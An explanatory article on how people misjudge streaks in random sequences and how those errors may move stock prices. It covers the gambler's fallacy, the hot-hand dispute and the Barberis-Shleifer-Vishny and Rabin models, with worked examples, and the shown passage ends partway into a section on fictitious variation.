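# How investors judge streaks in random stock returns, and whether those judgments move prices

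## Streaks in random sequences and the two ways people misjudge them

Some investors expect a stock that has risen several times in a row to fall back. Others expect it to keep rising, and one person may hold either view on different days. If past returns carry no information about the next one, both views are wrong. Psychologists studied these two errors in people's guesses about coins, cards and roulette wheels. Economists have asked whether investors make them too, and whether investors trade enough money on them to move prices.

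A stock's return is the percentage change in its price over some period, counting any dividend. Returns are independent when past returns do not help forecast the next one. A price that moves in independent steps follows a random walk, and its level still depends heavily on its past levels. Suppose a stock starts at 100 and gains or loses 1 each day with equal chance. After five gains it stands at 105, and the best forecast for the next day is also 105, because a gain and a loss are still equally likely. A company's earnings, or profits, are a separate sequence. They can grow every year for a decade while the stock's returns stay independent, provided that investors foresaw the growth and paid for it in advance.

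A streak is a run of consecutive outcomes with the same sign, counted back from the latest one. After a loss and then three gains, the current streak is three gains. A reversal is a change of sign from one outcome to the next, and the reversal rate is the proportion of steps that are reversals. The same sequence has one reversal in three steps, so its reversal rate is one third. If outcomes are independent and gains and losses are equally likely, the reversal rate averages one half. A slight upward tendency barely changes this. If a stock has a 53% chance of rising each day, the expected reversal rate is 2 × 0.53 × 0.47, or 49.8%.

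### How often chance produces streaks

Eight fair up-or-down outcomes have seven steps between them, and each step is equally likely to be a reversal or a continuation. That makes 2⁷ = 128 equally likely patterns. One pattern has no reversals and seven have exactly one, so the chance of at most one reversal is 8/128, or 6.25%. Such a sequence, for example five gains followed by three losses, looks very orderly, but about ten of 160 unrelated stocks with independent returns would show one over any eight periods.

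Shorter streaks are much more common. The streak reaches three days at some point in 94 of the 128 patterns (73%), and four days in 47 (37%). If ups and downs are equally likely and independent, a streak should reach five days about eight times in 250 trading days, and eight days about once. Most people would guess lower figures, and much of the psychology of streaks starts from that underestimate.

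### Two opposite expectations and a proposed common source

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a streak in a random sequence makes the opposite outcome more likely. The hot-hand belief, which takes its name from basketball, is the belief that a streak makes the same outcome more likely to happen again. The hot-hand belief is a fallacy only when the outcomes are independent. If a player really does shoot better on some days, fans who notice it are not mistaken.

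In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described a mental shortcut they called representativeness, which could explain the gambler's fallacy. People judge how likely something is to have come from a given source by how closely it resembles that source. A fair coin gives heads half the time and in no particular order, so people expect even a short series of tosses to look balanced and disorderly. They rate heads-tails-heads-tails-tails-heads as likelier than three heads followed by three tails, although each exact sequence has a 1 in 64 chance. After a long run of red at roulette, most people think black is due because it would bring the results closer to the mix of red and black they expect from the wheel.

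Tversky and Kahneman observed that chance dilutes such deviations but does not correct them. Suppose a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row. The next 1,000 tosses should produce about 500 heads, for a total of about 510 in 1,010, or 50.5%. The surplus of ten heads remains, but the proportion is close to one half because ten is small relative to 1,010 tosses.

In 1971, the same two psychologists had given the name "law of small numbers" to the mistaken belief that even a small sample closely resembles the population it comes from. The economist Matthew Rabin reviewed the evidence for this error in *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (2000), a draft that became one of the standard models of it. In one question he reports, the average IQ of eighth graders in a city is 100, a researcher picks 50 of them at random, and the first child tested has an IQ of 150. The researcher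 should expect an average of 101 for all 50, because the other 49 children should average 100 and the first child adds 50 extra points to the total. When Abraham and Schulz put the question to 22 people in 1984, 13 answered 100 and only three answered 101. For the average to be 100, the other children would have to average slightly below 100, as if to make up for the first.

People who expect small samples to closely resemble the population also pay too little attention to sample size. Tversky and Kahneman told undergraduates about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, and asked which recorded more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. Of the 95 students, 53 thought the numbers would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. If boys and girls are equally likely, the small hospital should have about 55 such days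 and the large one about 25. The same problem arises when someone compares one fund manager's three-year record with another's twenty-year record.

The expectation that short sequences will balance leads to the gambler's fallacy when people are sure about the source, but it can lead to the hot-hand belief when they are unsure. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair, and who expects fair coins to balance quickly, will expect tails after three heads. Someone who is unsure about the coin may take the three heads as a sign that it is biased, because they think a fair coin would have balanced by then, and will expect more heads. In Rabin's example, an investor believes that an average financial analyst succeeds in one year out of two. If the investor also believes that this ratio shows up reliably over short periods, two good years in a row will seem to prove unusual talent. Economists call this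 over-inference, which means drawing a stronger conclusion about the source of a sequence than a short sample supports.

People can give a short, striking sample too much weight relative to a long one and still change their minds too little overall. Tversky and Kahneman described an urn of red and white balls in which two thirds are one color. One person draws five balls and gets four red and one white; another draws twenty and gets twelve red and eight white. If a red majority and a white majority were equally likely beforehand, the small sample supports a red majority at odds of 8 to 1 and the large one at 16 to 1. Most people feel that the small sample is stronger evidence, because 80% red looks more like a mostly red urn than 60% does. Yet the odds they state in such problems are also far less extreme than the correct ones, an underuse of evidence that psychologists call conservatism.

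A principle that can produce either expectation explains little unless it specifies in advance when each will occur. Rao and Hastie examine this question in six experiments in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*. They trace both patterns to the observer's mental model of what generates the sequence, and find that the strength of the observer's prior belief in a base rate affects the result. On this view, a roulette wheel should produce the gambler's fallacy because few people doubt how it works. A stock is a harder case because an investor may regard its daily moves as noise and its yearly record as a sign of good management.

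### What people do with coins and cards

When people are asked to make up a random sequence, they switch between outcomes too often. They also judge sequences with too many alternations to be the most random, as Falk and Konold reported in *Making Sense of Randomness* (1997).

Two experiments by the psychologists Rapoport and Budescu measured this habit. In one, people wrote down 150 imaginary tosses of a fair coin. In the other, they called out 150 imaginary draws from a deck of five red and five black cards, with each card replaced after its draw. In Rabin's average of the two tasks, participants switched from one outcome to the other about 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They became less likely to repeat an outcome as the streak grew, doing so 46% of the time after it had come up once, 38% after two in a row and about 30% after three or more. As a result, all four outcomes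 were the same in only about 4% of groups of four successive calls, against 12.5% for a real coin. Rapoport and Budescu judged that about 70% of their participants leaned toward alternation, 15% leaned toward repetition and the others showed no consistent habit.

Inventing a sequence is an unusual task, though, and probably exaggerates the error. When Rapoport and Budescu had pairs of people play a game with real payoffs for being unpredictable, the switching rate dropped from 58 or 59% to 52 or 53%. Kareev found something similar in 1992. Among college students who imagined ten coin tosses, 48% produced exactly five heads and five tails, compared with 33% of those who guessed the results of ten real tosses. A fair coin does so about a quarter of the time.

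A person who calls tails after four heads may not believe that tails is more likely, since with a fair coin every guess is equally good and the call loses nothing. Gold and Hester got around this problem in a 1987 experiment, which Rabin describes in detail. University of Pittsburgh undergraduates heard an experimenter announce the flips of a coin with one red and one black side, though the announced results followed a fixed script. After four reds in a row, each student could take 70 points for certain or gamble on the next flip for 100. Of the students who would win on red, 24 out of 29 took the certain points, compared with only 8 out of 30 of those who would win on black. The students acted as if black were more likely. Gold and Hester made other students wait 24 minutes before the critical flip, and the gap shrank to 18 of 32 taking the certain points when red would win and 13 of 29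 when black would, so the wait apparently made black seem less "due".

*Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) reports more recent experiments that paid participants for accuracy and still found the gambler's fallacy. Participants were asked how often heads came up in a large fixed set of simulated coin flips. Their average answer was between 44% and 50% for a first flip, depending on the setting, and between 32% and 37% for a flip that followed nine heads. The individual answers suggest that fewer than half of the participants held the fallacy, though it was far more common than the opposite bias. An average of 35% can therefore come from a minority who hold the fallacy strongly and a majority who answer correctly.

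Participants in the study by Benjamin and colleagues also gave contradictory answers. After nine heads, the average participant thought another head about half as frequent as a tail. Nine heads and one tail can occur in ten different orders, so this belief implies that nine heads in ten flips is at least 20 times as common as ten heads. When asked directly about sets of ten flips, the same people put the ratio near its true value of 10. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that no single coherent belief about the coin, even a mistaken one, could produce both answers. This is a problem for nearly all formal economic models of such errors, which assume that people reason consistently from a false belief about how the data arise. Theorists still use that approach. For example, *Belief in Mean Reversion and the Law of Small Numbers* (Noor and Payró, 2026) models a person who underestimates streaks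 as someone who thinks the coin's bias shifts to offset its past results.

In 1961 Edwards had air force trainees predict 1,000 signals of two kinds, shown one at a time, without telling them how the sequence was generated. According to Rabin, Edwards reported signs of the gambler's fallacy in the first 200 trials and the opposite pattern in the last 600. The trainees may have stopped believing that the source was balanced as the trials went on, but the design makes it impossible to tell.

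Lotteries give the cleanest test outside the laboratory because the draws are random and the bets are real. In New Jersey's three-digit game, the winners split a fixed part of the money bet, so a number pays more when fewer people choose it. Terrell's study of the draws from 1988 to 1992, which Rabin also summarizes, found that numbers that won again within a week paid $349 on average, against $260 for winners that had not come up in the previous eight weeks. Only eight numbers repeated that quickly, but the payouts to numbers that repeated within two, three and eight weeks were also above $260. Players avoided recent winners, which raised the payouts on those numbers. Betting on them still lost money on average, because a 50-cent ticket with a 1-in-1,000 chance of $349 is worth about 35 cents.

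### The dispute over basketball

For three decades the leading evidence that people see streaks where none exist came from basketball. In 1985 Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had 26 players from Cornell University's teams take about 100 shots each, from a distance where they would hit roughly half. The players hit 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all players, coaches and fans believed in the hot hand, so Gilovich and colleagues concluded the belief was a widespread illusion. Finance researchers later cited the hot hand fallacy as a possible explanation for puzzles in markets.

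*Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) identifies a flaw in the comparison. Three tosses of a fair coin are enough to show it. The relevant quantity is the proportion of heads among the tosses that come right after a head.

| Three tosses | Results written down | Proportion of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
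| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The eight sequences are equally likely, and six of them have a proportion to average. The average is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1)/6 = 5/12, which is less than one half. The coin is fair, and four of the eight results written down in the table are heads. The average falls short because it gives each sequence equal weight, so HHH, which contributes two heads, counts no more than HTT, which contributes a single tail.

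The bias shrinks as sequences get longer and grows with the length of the streak. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the expected proportion of heads after five heads in a row is 35%. Miller and Sanjurjo calculated that in the Cornell experiment, a shooter with a constant 50% chance of scoring should appear to do 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. Players who did slightly better after hits were therefore well above this benchmark. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figure for the bias, the average difference rose from 3 points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7, and 19 of the 25 players with enough data shot better after hits. A permutation test, which avoids the bias by comparing each player's record with every reordering of the same hits and misses, gave much the same result.

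Researchers still dispute how far this vindicates the fans. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, reanalyzed the Cornell data with permutation tests that account for the number of players tested. They could consistently reject randomness for only one of the 26 players, who made 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 out of 18. They also showed that the available shooting experiments are too small to detect deviations of a plausible size, so the lack of evidence for the other players does not show that their shooting was random. It seems safe to say that some players are streaky some of the time. It is still unclear whether people overestimate streakiness, and Miller and Sanjurjo themselves think it possible, perhaps even likely, that professionals sometimes see a hot hand that is not there.

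### What the correction means for markets

Writers on finance can no longer cite basketball as proof that people imagine streaks. The evidence from coins still holds, because in most of it the true chance is one half by design and researchers don't have to estimate it from short records. The bias is also far too small to explain the repetition rates in the sequences that Rapoport and Budescu's participants made up, although those rates come from sequences of 150 calls. Miller and Sanjurjo's formula gives an expected repetition rate of 49.7% after a single head in 150 fair tosses, while participants repeated themselves 46% of the time after one occurrence and about 30% of the time after three or more.

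This effect can mislead people who study returns, however. If an analyst takes a few months of data on each of many stocks, computes how often a gain followed three gains for each stock, and averages the results, the analyst will find too many reversals even if all the returns are independent. Miller and Sanjurjo give the example of a forecaster of daily stock moves whose clients judge the forecasts by their success rate over three months. By predicting a reversal after each streak and making no other forecasts, the forecaster can expect a success rate above one half without any skill. A fixed bet at even odds on every forecast would still earn nothing on average, because the high success rates come disproportionately from periods with few forecasts. Miller and Sanjurjo suggest that the same effect may help the gambler's fallacy persist, because people who remember the share of streaks that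 ended in each episode, but forget how many streaks there were, will find their belief confirmed by experience.

Investors who expect trends may be right, because actual returns are only approximately independent. Stocks that have outperformed others have tended to keep doing so over about 3 to 12 months and to lag over 3 to 5 years. A belief in trends can therefore be judged wrong only relative to a stated process. It is wrong by construction to expect a computer-generated random walk to keep climbing because it has climbed so far, but an investor who expects last year's best stocks to stay ahead for a few more months may well be right. Showing that this investor is biased would require showing that they expect a stronger trend than the one in the data.

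## Theory: investors who believe earnings switch between reverting and trending

Stock prices seem to respond too little to single pieces of company news and too much to long series of similar news. By the late 1990s many studies had reported one pattern or the other, but the early behavioral models did not explain the two together. *A model of investor sentiment* (Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny, 1998) proposed that both patterns come from one mistaken belief about company earnings.

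In this model, a company's earnings follow a random walk in which rises and falls are equally likely. The investor does not know this and believes the company is always in either a reverting regime or a trending regime. In the reverting regime, a rise in earnings will probably be followed by a fall, and in the trending regime, by another rise. When the news is mixed, the investor thinks the company is in the reverting regime and underreacts to each announcement. After a string of good news, the investor comes to think the trending regime is more likely and expects too much. The streaks in this theory are therefore in earnings changes, and patterns in returns result from the investor's mistakes about earnings.

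### The psychology behind the model

Barberis and colleagues drew on two findings from psychology. One is conservatism, the tendency in urn problems to revise probabilities less in response to new evidence than Bayes' theorem requires. Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, reported that people revise their opinions in the right direction but typically need two to five observations to move as far as one should take them. In three earlier experiments, Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, had found that conservatism was weaker when each observation was less informative.

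The other finding is representativeness, which Tversky and Kahneman had used to explain the gambler's fallacy. Barberis and colleagues used it to explain the opposite error, expecting a streak to continue. A company whose earnings have grown for several years resembles a typical growth company, and investors may classify it as one without considering how few companies keep growing for long. Even if earnings are equally likely to rise or fall each year, about 31 of every 1,000 companies will report five rises in five years.

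Conservatism and representativeness have opposite effects, so a theory that uses both has to explain when each one dominates. Barberis and colleagues based their explanation on the psychologists Griffin and Tversky's distinction between the strength of evidence and its weight. Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, illustrated the distinction with a letter of recommendation, where strength is how warm the praise is and weight is how credible the writer is. In a statistical sample, strength is how lopsided the result is and weight is the sample size. People respond mainly to strength, so they are overconfident when strength is high and weight is low, and underconfident when strength is low and weight is high.

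For example, suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but nobody knows which side. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favors heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Five heads and no tails give odds of 1.5⁵, about 7.6 to 1. Eleven heads and six tails give the same odds, because heads again lead by five. The correct probability is 88% in both cases, but Griffin and Tversky's participants estimated it at 92.5% for the small, lopsided sample and 64.5% for the large one.

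Barberis and colleagues saw the same contrast in earnings news. If earnings follow a random walk, the latest figure is the best forecast of all later ones, so it has great weight. But investors may overlook it because a single number forms no pattern. Five years of steady growth look impressive, although in a random walk they don't help predict the next change.

Later experiments support parts of this account. In *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations*, Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues (2015) repeated Griffin and Tversky's test with 111 people at the University of Durham. They rolled dice in front of the participants and inferred their beliefs from bets for money. Participants still responded more to small, lopsided samples than to equally informative large ones. After adjusting for participants' dislike of risk, the average gap was about 6 percentage points (about 12 without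 the adjustment), compared with 20.6 in the original study. With the adjustment, participants underreacted to every kind of sample, and did so more when the sample was large, which fits the model's account of single announcements better than its account of strings of them.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones. They found this in two kinds of experiment, and also in sports betting and financial markets. By a strong signal they mean an informative one, which is closer to what Griffin and Tversky called weight. On that reading, their results support the predictions that investors underreact to the latest earnings figure and overreact to a string of similar ones.

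How people react to information also depends on what they are asked. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) found that participants given the same information underreacted when they judged which hidden state had produced it, but overreacted when they forecast future outcomes. The classic experiments on conservatism mostly asked about hidden states, such as which urn a ball came from. A stock's price depends on forecasts, so those experiments may be a poor guide to how investors respond to earnings.

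The psychology experiments did not show Barberis and colleagues how many rises in a row would push a price too high, or how far. They therefore wrote that the evidence had motivated their model, but that it would be wrong to say they had derived the model from it. They thought a real test would need an objective way to rate the strength and weight of news in advance. As suggestive evidence, they mention that the price of a single-country fund responds more to news about its holdings when that country is on the front page. Researchers are still looking for a general rule for when people overreact or underreact. For instance, *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) combines limited attention with imprecise processing in a model that predicts overreaction in complex environments.

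Edwards thought that conservatism arises mainly because people understand each observation but combine several of them badly. The model's investor instead combines observations perfectly, by Bayes' theorem, but has a false idea of how earnings behave. The contradictory answers about coin flips that Benjamin and colleagues collected are a reason to doubt that real people are so consistent.

### What the investor believes about earnings

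In each period, which Barberis and colleagues treat as roughly a year, earnings rise or fall by a fixed amount y. The investor believes that the chance of a rise depends on the latest change and on the regime:

| Latest change | Reverting regime: rise next | Reverting regime: fall next | Trending regime: rise next | Trending regime: fall next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | πL | 1 − πL | πH | 1 − πH |
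| Fall | 1 − πL | πL | 1 − πH | πH |

Here πL is the chance that the next change repeats the sign of the last one in the reverting regime, and it is below one half. The corresponding chance in the trending regime, πH, is above one half. The investor also believes that the company switches between regimes from time to time:

| Regime now | Reverting next | Trending next |
|---|---|---|
| Reverting | 1 − λ1 | λ1 |
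| Trending | λ2 | 1 − λ2 |

Barberis and colleagues illustrate the model with πL = 1/3, πH = 3/4, λ1 = 0.1 and λ2 = 0.3. With these values, the investor expects reverting spells to last ten periods on average and trending spells a little over three. The investor therefore expects the company to spend three quarters of its time in the reverting regime.

The investor is certain of these four numbers and tries to work out only which regime the company is in. Let q be the investor's probability that the latest change came from the reverting regime. Allowing for a possible switch, the probability that the reverting regime will govern the next change is

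A = (1 − λ1)q + λ2(1 − q),

and the probability for the trending regime is B = 1 − A. When the next change arrives, Bayes' theorem gives more credit to the regime that made it more likely. The new value of q is

q′ = AπL / (AπL + BπH) if the sign repeats, and

q′ = A(1 − πL) / (A(1 − πL) + B(1 − πH)) if it changes.

Suppose that earnings have just risen and q is 0.5. Then A is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6, and B is 0.4. If earnings rise again, q′ is (0.6 × 1/3) / (0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 3/4) = 0.2/0.5 = 0.40. Two more rises and then a fall continue the example:

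| Change in earnings | A | q afterwards | Investor's probability that the next change repeats the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise (start) | – | 0.50 | 50% |
| Rise | 0.60 | 0.40 | 53% |
| Rise | 0.54 | 0.34 | 54% |
| Rise | 0.51 | 0.31 | 55% |
| Fall | 0.49 | 0.72 | 45% |

One fall more than undoes the effect of three repeated rises. A change of sign is 2.7 times as likely in the reverting regime as in the trending one, while a repeat is only 2.25 times as likely in the trending regime. The investor also believes the company spends most of its time in the reverting regime and expects it to drift back there.

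In this example, q never falls below 0.28, however long a string lasts, or rises above 0.95, however long earnings alternate. The investor therefore puts the probability of a repeat between about 39% and 55%, when the true probability is always 50%. If earnings are random, q averages about 0.71 and the investor's probability of a repeat averages about 45%. So the investor usually expects a reversal. The investor expects a repeat only after a string, and even then considers it only slightly more likely than a reversal.

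That usual expectation has the form of the gambler's fallacy, but Barberis and colleagues use the reverting regime to represent conservatism. An investor who expects part of a rise in earnings to disappear will pay too little for the stock, and so will one who gives the announcement too little weight. Researchers therefore cannot tell from prices alone which error investors are making.

Real earnings do not quite follow a random walk. Bernard and Thomas compared each quarter's earnings with those of the same quarter a year earlier at 2,626 companies between 1974 and 1986. The change in one quarter had a correlation of 0.34 with the change in the next quarter, 0.19 and 0.06 with the changes two and three quarters later, and −0.24 with the change four quarters later. Barberis and colleagues assume a random walk for simplicity, and argue that underreaction requires only that investors believe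 earnings are more likely to reverse than they really are. If earnings trend for a few quarters, an investor who expects them to reverse makes a larger error than if earnings followed a random walk.

### From beliefs to prices

In the model the company pays out all its earnings as dividends, and the investor is indifferent to risk and discounts future dividends at a constant rate δ. The price is the present value of the earnings that the investor expects. Someone who knew that earnings follow a random walk would expect them to stay at their current level N on average, and would pay N/δ. Barberis and colleagues show that their investor pays

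P = N/δ + y(p1 − p2q),

where y is now positive if the latest change was a rise and negative if it was a fall. The constants p1 and p2 depend on the discount rate and the investor's four probabilities. The second term is the error in the price.

Suppose the company earns $10 a share, earnings change by 10 cents each period, and the discount rate is 10%. The correct price is $100, and each change in earnings should move it by $1. With the probabilities in the example, the price after a rise exceeds the correct price by 39 cents minus 57 cents times q. It is therefore too high when q is below 0.68 and too low when q is above that.

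When earnings rise after a period of alternating changes and q is 0.90, the price is 13 cents too low because the investor expects a reversal. If earnings rise again, the surprise raises the price by $1.11. If they fall, as the investor expected, the price drops by only 73 cents. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the price gains 19 cents on average. This is underreaction, which Barberis and colleagues define as a higher average return after good news than after bad news.

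After the fourth rise in earnings in a row in the worked example, q is 0.31 and the price is 21 cents too high. A fifth rise would add $1.01 to the price, but a fall would take off $1.19, so the price loses 9 cents on average. After four falls in a row, all these figures have the opposite sign, so the price gains 9 cents on average. Barberis and colleagues call this overreaction, which they define as a lower average return after a long series of good news than after an equally long series of bad news.

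The investor does not expect a streak in returns in either case. The investor always pays exactly what the stock seems to be worth, so expects to earn the same 10% after any history of earnings. Only someone who knew the true process could predict higher or lower returns. The theory does not include the belief that a stock will keep rising because it has risen.

A trader who knew the true process would buy after isolated good news and sell after long strings of it. The model excludes such traders. Barberis and colleagues argue, based on earlier work, that the risk of further mispricing would keep such traders from fully correcting prices.

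### When the model produces both effects

The two effects occur together only if the investor expects reversals most of the time but can still come to expect a trend. Barberis and colleagues kept the switching probabilities λ1 and λ2 at 0.1 and 0.3, varied πL and πH in steps of 0.01, and found that a wide range of combinations met their conditions for both effects. They also found such ranges for other switching probabilities. The investor does not have to believe that the reverting regime is more common.

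The model fails when πL and πH are both low or both high. If πL were 0.2 and πH were 0.6, with the same switching probabilities as before, the investor would never put the chance of a repeat above 48%. Even a long string of rises would then leave the price too low. If πL were 0.45 and πH were 0.9, the investor would almost always expect a repeat, and would overreact to single announcements as well as to strings.

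Barberis and colleagues also simulated six years of earnings for 2,000 companies, using the probabilities from the example. Each company's earnings followed an independent random walk, and they calculated prices from the model. Over periods of one to four years, they compared companies whose earnings had risen every year with those whose earnings had fallen every year. They also compared the tenth of companies with the best past returns with the tenth with the worst. The table shows how much higher the first group's return was than the second's in the following year, in percentage points, for each comparison.

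| Length of record | Earnings rose every year, minus fell every year | Highest past returns, minus lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 2 years | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 years | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| 4 years | −3.1 | −1.8 |

A short record of good news predicts higher returns, while a long one predicts lower returns. The simulation also reproduced the known pattern that companies with high earnings relative to price outperform those with low earnings relative to price. The top tenth of companies by this measure outperformed the bottom tenth by about 4.4 percentage points in the next year. Higher risk cannot explain the simulated gap, because the investor in the simulation is indifferent to risk.

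The signs of these figures matter more than their sizes. Barberis and colleagues had to keep changes in earnings small to stop simulated earnings from turning negative, which also made the differences in returns small. They did not test for statistical significance, and they chose probabilities from well inside the range that yields both effects. The simulation therefore confirms that the model behaves as its equations imply, but does not test it against real markets. Even the need for a theory with both effects was disputed. In the same journal issue, Fama (1998) concluded that neither overreaction nor underreaction dominated the studies of long-term returns, as one would expect if the anomalies were due to chance.

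Investors underreact to quarterly earnings surprises even at companies with several years of strong growth, where the model predicts overreaction. Barberis and colleagues accept that the model cannot explain this. They suggest a version in which investors estimate the level and growth rate of earnings separately. Such investors could be too optimistic about long-term growth and still respond too little to the latest quarter.

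Dividend cuts raise a similar problem. Prices usually keep falling for some time after a cut, even though one might expect investors to overreact to it because cuts often follow a string of poor earnings. Barberis and colleagues reply that a dividend cut is a different kind of news and does not extend the string of earnings figures. That may be right, but the model does not specify which announcements investors will treat as one series, which makes it easier to fit to the evidence after the fact.

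### Why the investor never learns

After a thousand announcements, the investor still believes in the two regimes and the same four probabilities. One objection is that a real investor would eventually notice that earnings changes repeat their sign half the time. Barberis and colleagues concede that an investor who initially gave the random walk some chance of being true would discover it. They defend excluding that possibility on psychological grounds, arguing that people learn slowly and find it hard to shake off biases such as conservatism and representativeness.

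The mistake would also be hard to detect in one company's earnings, because the investor's forecasts in the example are never far from the correct 50%. An observer who initially thought the random walk and the two-regime theory equally likely would need, on average, nearly 300 announcements before the odds reached 20 to 1 in favor of the random walk. With annual earnings, that would take almost three centuries. However, an observer who pooled the records of 300 unrelated companies could gather as much evidence in one year. Slow learning therefore better explains why the mistake would persist in an investor who follows a few stocks than in a whole market with thousands of companies and professional analysts.

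Brav and Heaton (2002), in *Competing Theories of Financial Anomalies*, question whether the investor has to be irrational. The usual ideal in finance assumes that investors process information correctly and know how the economy works. Behavioral theories drop the first assumption. Theories of what Brav and Heaton call rational structural uncertainty drop the second, so investors reason correctly but have to learn how the economy works. Brav and Heaton find the two kinds of theory so similar in their mathematics and predictions that they are difficult to tell apart.

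An investor who reasons correctly can behave much like the investor in the model of Barberis and colleagues. Suppose that an investor does not know how often a company's earnings changes repeat their sign. From general experience, the investor starts with a belief equivalent to having seen two repeats and three changes of sign, and so puts the probability of a repeat at 2/5, or 40%. Each new observation adds to the count. After one repeat the probability rises to 3/6, or 50%, and after three repeats in a row it is 5/8, or 62.5%. The investor therefore expects a reversal at first and a continuation after a string of repeats. If earnings are in fact a random walk, prices will underreact to single announcements at first and overreact to strings, and a researcher looking back at the data may mistake this for bias.

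The two investors differ later on. After 100 more announcements, half of them repeats, the rational investor who started at 40% would put the chance of a repeat at 52/105, or 49.5%. That investor's mistakes should also cancel out across companies if the starting belief was accurate on average, because earnings would really trend at some companies and reverse at others. A pattern that holds across thousands of stocks for decades is therefore hard to explain by rational learning. It is easier to explain if the economy keeps changing, because old records then lose their value and investors have to start learning again.

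Brav and Heaton add that rational learning matters even if irrational investors cause the anomalies. Whether a price pattern disappears may depend on how well arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing, and their clients can learn from the evidence. A fund manager who sees stocks fall after long runs of good earnings must decide whether the pattern comes from a mistake that other investors will keep making or from conditions that no longer hold.

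## Theory: the law of small numbers as a source of both errors

Barberis and colleagues used two psychological tendencies to explain why investors sometimes expect reversals and sometimes trends. A rival theory derives both expectations from the law of small numbers alone. In this theory, people come to believe in a hot hand because they infer too much from small samples when they are unsure what process generates the outcomes.

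### An urn that runs out

Rabin turned this idea into a formal model. Independent outcomes are like draws from an urn when someone puts each ball back before the next draw. A believer in the law of small numbers imagines that the balls stay out. The urn starts with N balls, and the share of them marked "success" equals the source's true success rate, θ. After one success, θN − 1 of the remaining N − 1 balls are successes, so the believer puts the chance of a second success at

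(θN − 1)/(N − 1),

which is always less than θ.

For a fair coin and an urn of ten balls, the believer puts the chance of another head at 4/9 (44%) after one head, 3/8 (38%) after two and 2/7 (29%) after three. When Rapoport and Budescu's participants made up coin tosses, they repeated the previous outcome at almost exactly these rates. A larger urn makes the fallacy weaker. With 100 balls, the believer's estimate after one head is 49.5%, and as N grows without limit, the believer's forecasts approach the correct 50%.

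If nobody refilled the urn of ten, the believer would be certain of a tail after five heads. Rabin therefore assumes that the believer imagines a fresh urn after every two draws. He concedes that this schedule is artificial, but it keeps the mathematics manageable because the believer then treats each pair of outcomes as independent of the others. The believer otherwise reasons well, starting with accurate beliefs about how common each kind of source is and updating them by Bayes' theorem.

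### How doubt about the source turns the forecast around

Suppose an investor follows a financial analyst who is equally likely to be bad, average or good. A bad analyst succeeds in 1/4 of years, an average one in 1/2 and a good one in 3/4. The investor thinks each year's result is drawn without replacement from an urn of four balls, which holds one success for a bad analyst, two for an average one and three for a good one. The table compares the true chance of two successes in a row with the chance the investor calculates.

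| Analyst | True chance of two successes | Believer's chance of two successes |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 | 1/4 × 0 = 0 |
| Average | 1/2 × 1/2 = 4/16 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/12 |
| Good | 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 | 3/4 × 2/3 = 6/12 |

After a single success, the believer correctly judges that the analyst has a 1/6 chance of being bad, a 1/3 chance of being average and a 1/2 chance of being good. But the believer's forecast for the next year is too low. A correct Bayesian weights the three success rates by these chances and gets 58%. The believer uses the same weights but thinks each urn has just lost a success, which lowers the three rates to 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and so gets 44%.

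After a second success, the believer rules out a bad analyst and puts the chance of a good one at 75%, when the correct figure is 64%. The next draw comes from a fresh urn, so the believer does not lower the forecast to balance out the earlier successes. The believer therefore puts the chance of a third success at 69%, when the correct figure is again 64%.

| Successes in a row | Believer: analyst is good | Correct | Believer: next year succeeds | Correct |
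|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 58% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% | 69% | 64% |
| 3 | 82% | 75% | 61% | 68% |
| 4 | 90% | 83% | 73% | 70% |

The last two columns cross back and forth because of the refilling schedule. After three successes, the fourth draw comes from an urn that has just lost a success, so the gambler's fallacy returns for a year. The example therefore does not imply that forecasts always turn after exactly two successes. The over-inference is steadier, since the believer is always too sure that the analyst is good from the second success on.

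Long records can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose a good analyst has six successful years and then two failures. The believer thinks that a good analyst's urn holds only one failure and a bad analyst's only one success, so neither type could produce both two failures from one urn and two successes from another. The believer concludes that the analyst must be average, despite a success rate of 3/4. Someone who saw only the totals would eventually get the right answer. Rabin doubts that this result matters much in practice, and it depends on the believer never questioning the urn.

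The model also suggests a way to distinguish the law of small numbers from conservatism, which can't be done from prices alone. After one piece of good news, a conservative investor underestimates the company, while a believer in the law of small numbers judges the company correctly and errs only in forecasting its next result too low. Rabin writes that evidence that people infer too little about the long run from short-term results would count against his account as the main explanation of underreaction. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, people underreacted when judging a hidden state and overreacted when forecasting outcomes, which fits his prediction badly.

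### Differences in skill that do not exist

People rarely know in advance how many analysts are good, so they have to learn it from track records. The law of small numbers then causes an error that Rabin calls fictitious variation, the belief that sources such as analysts differ when they are all alike.

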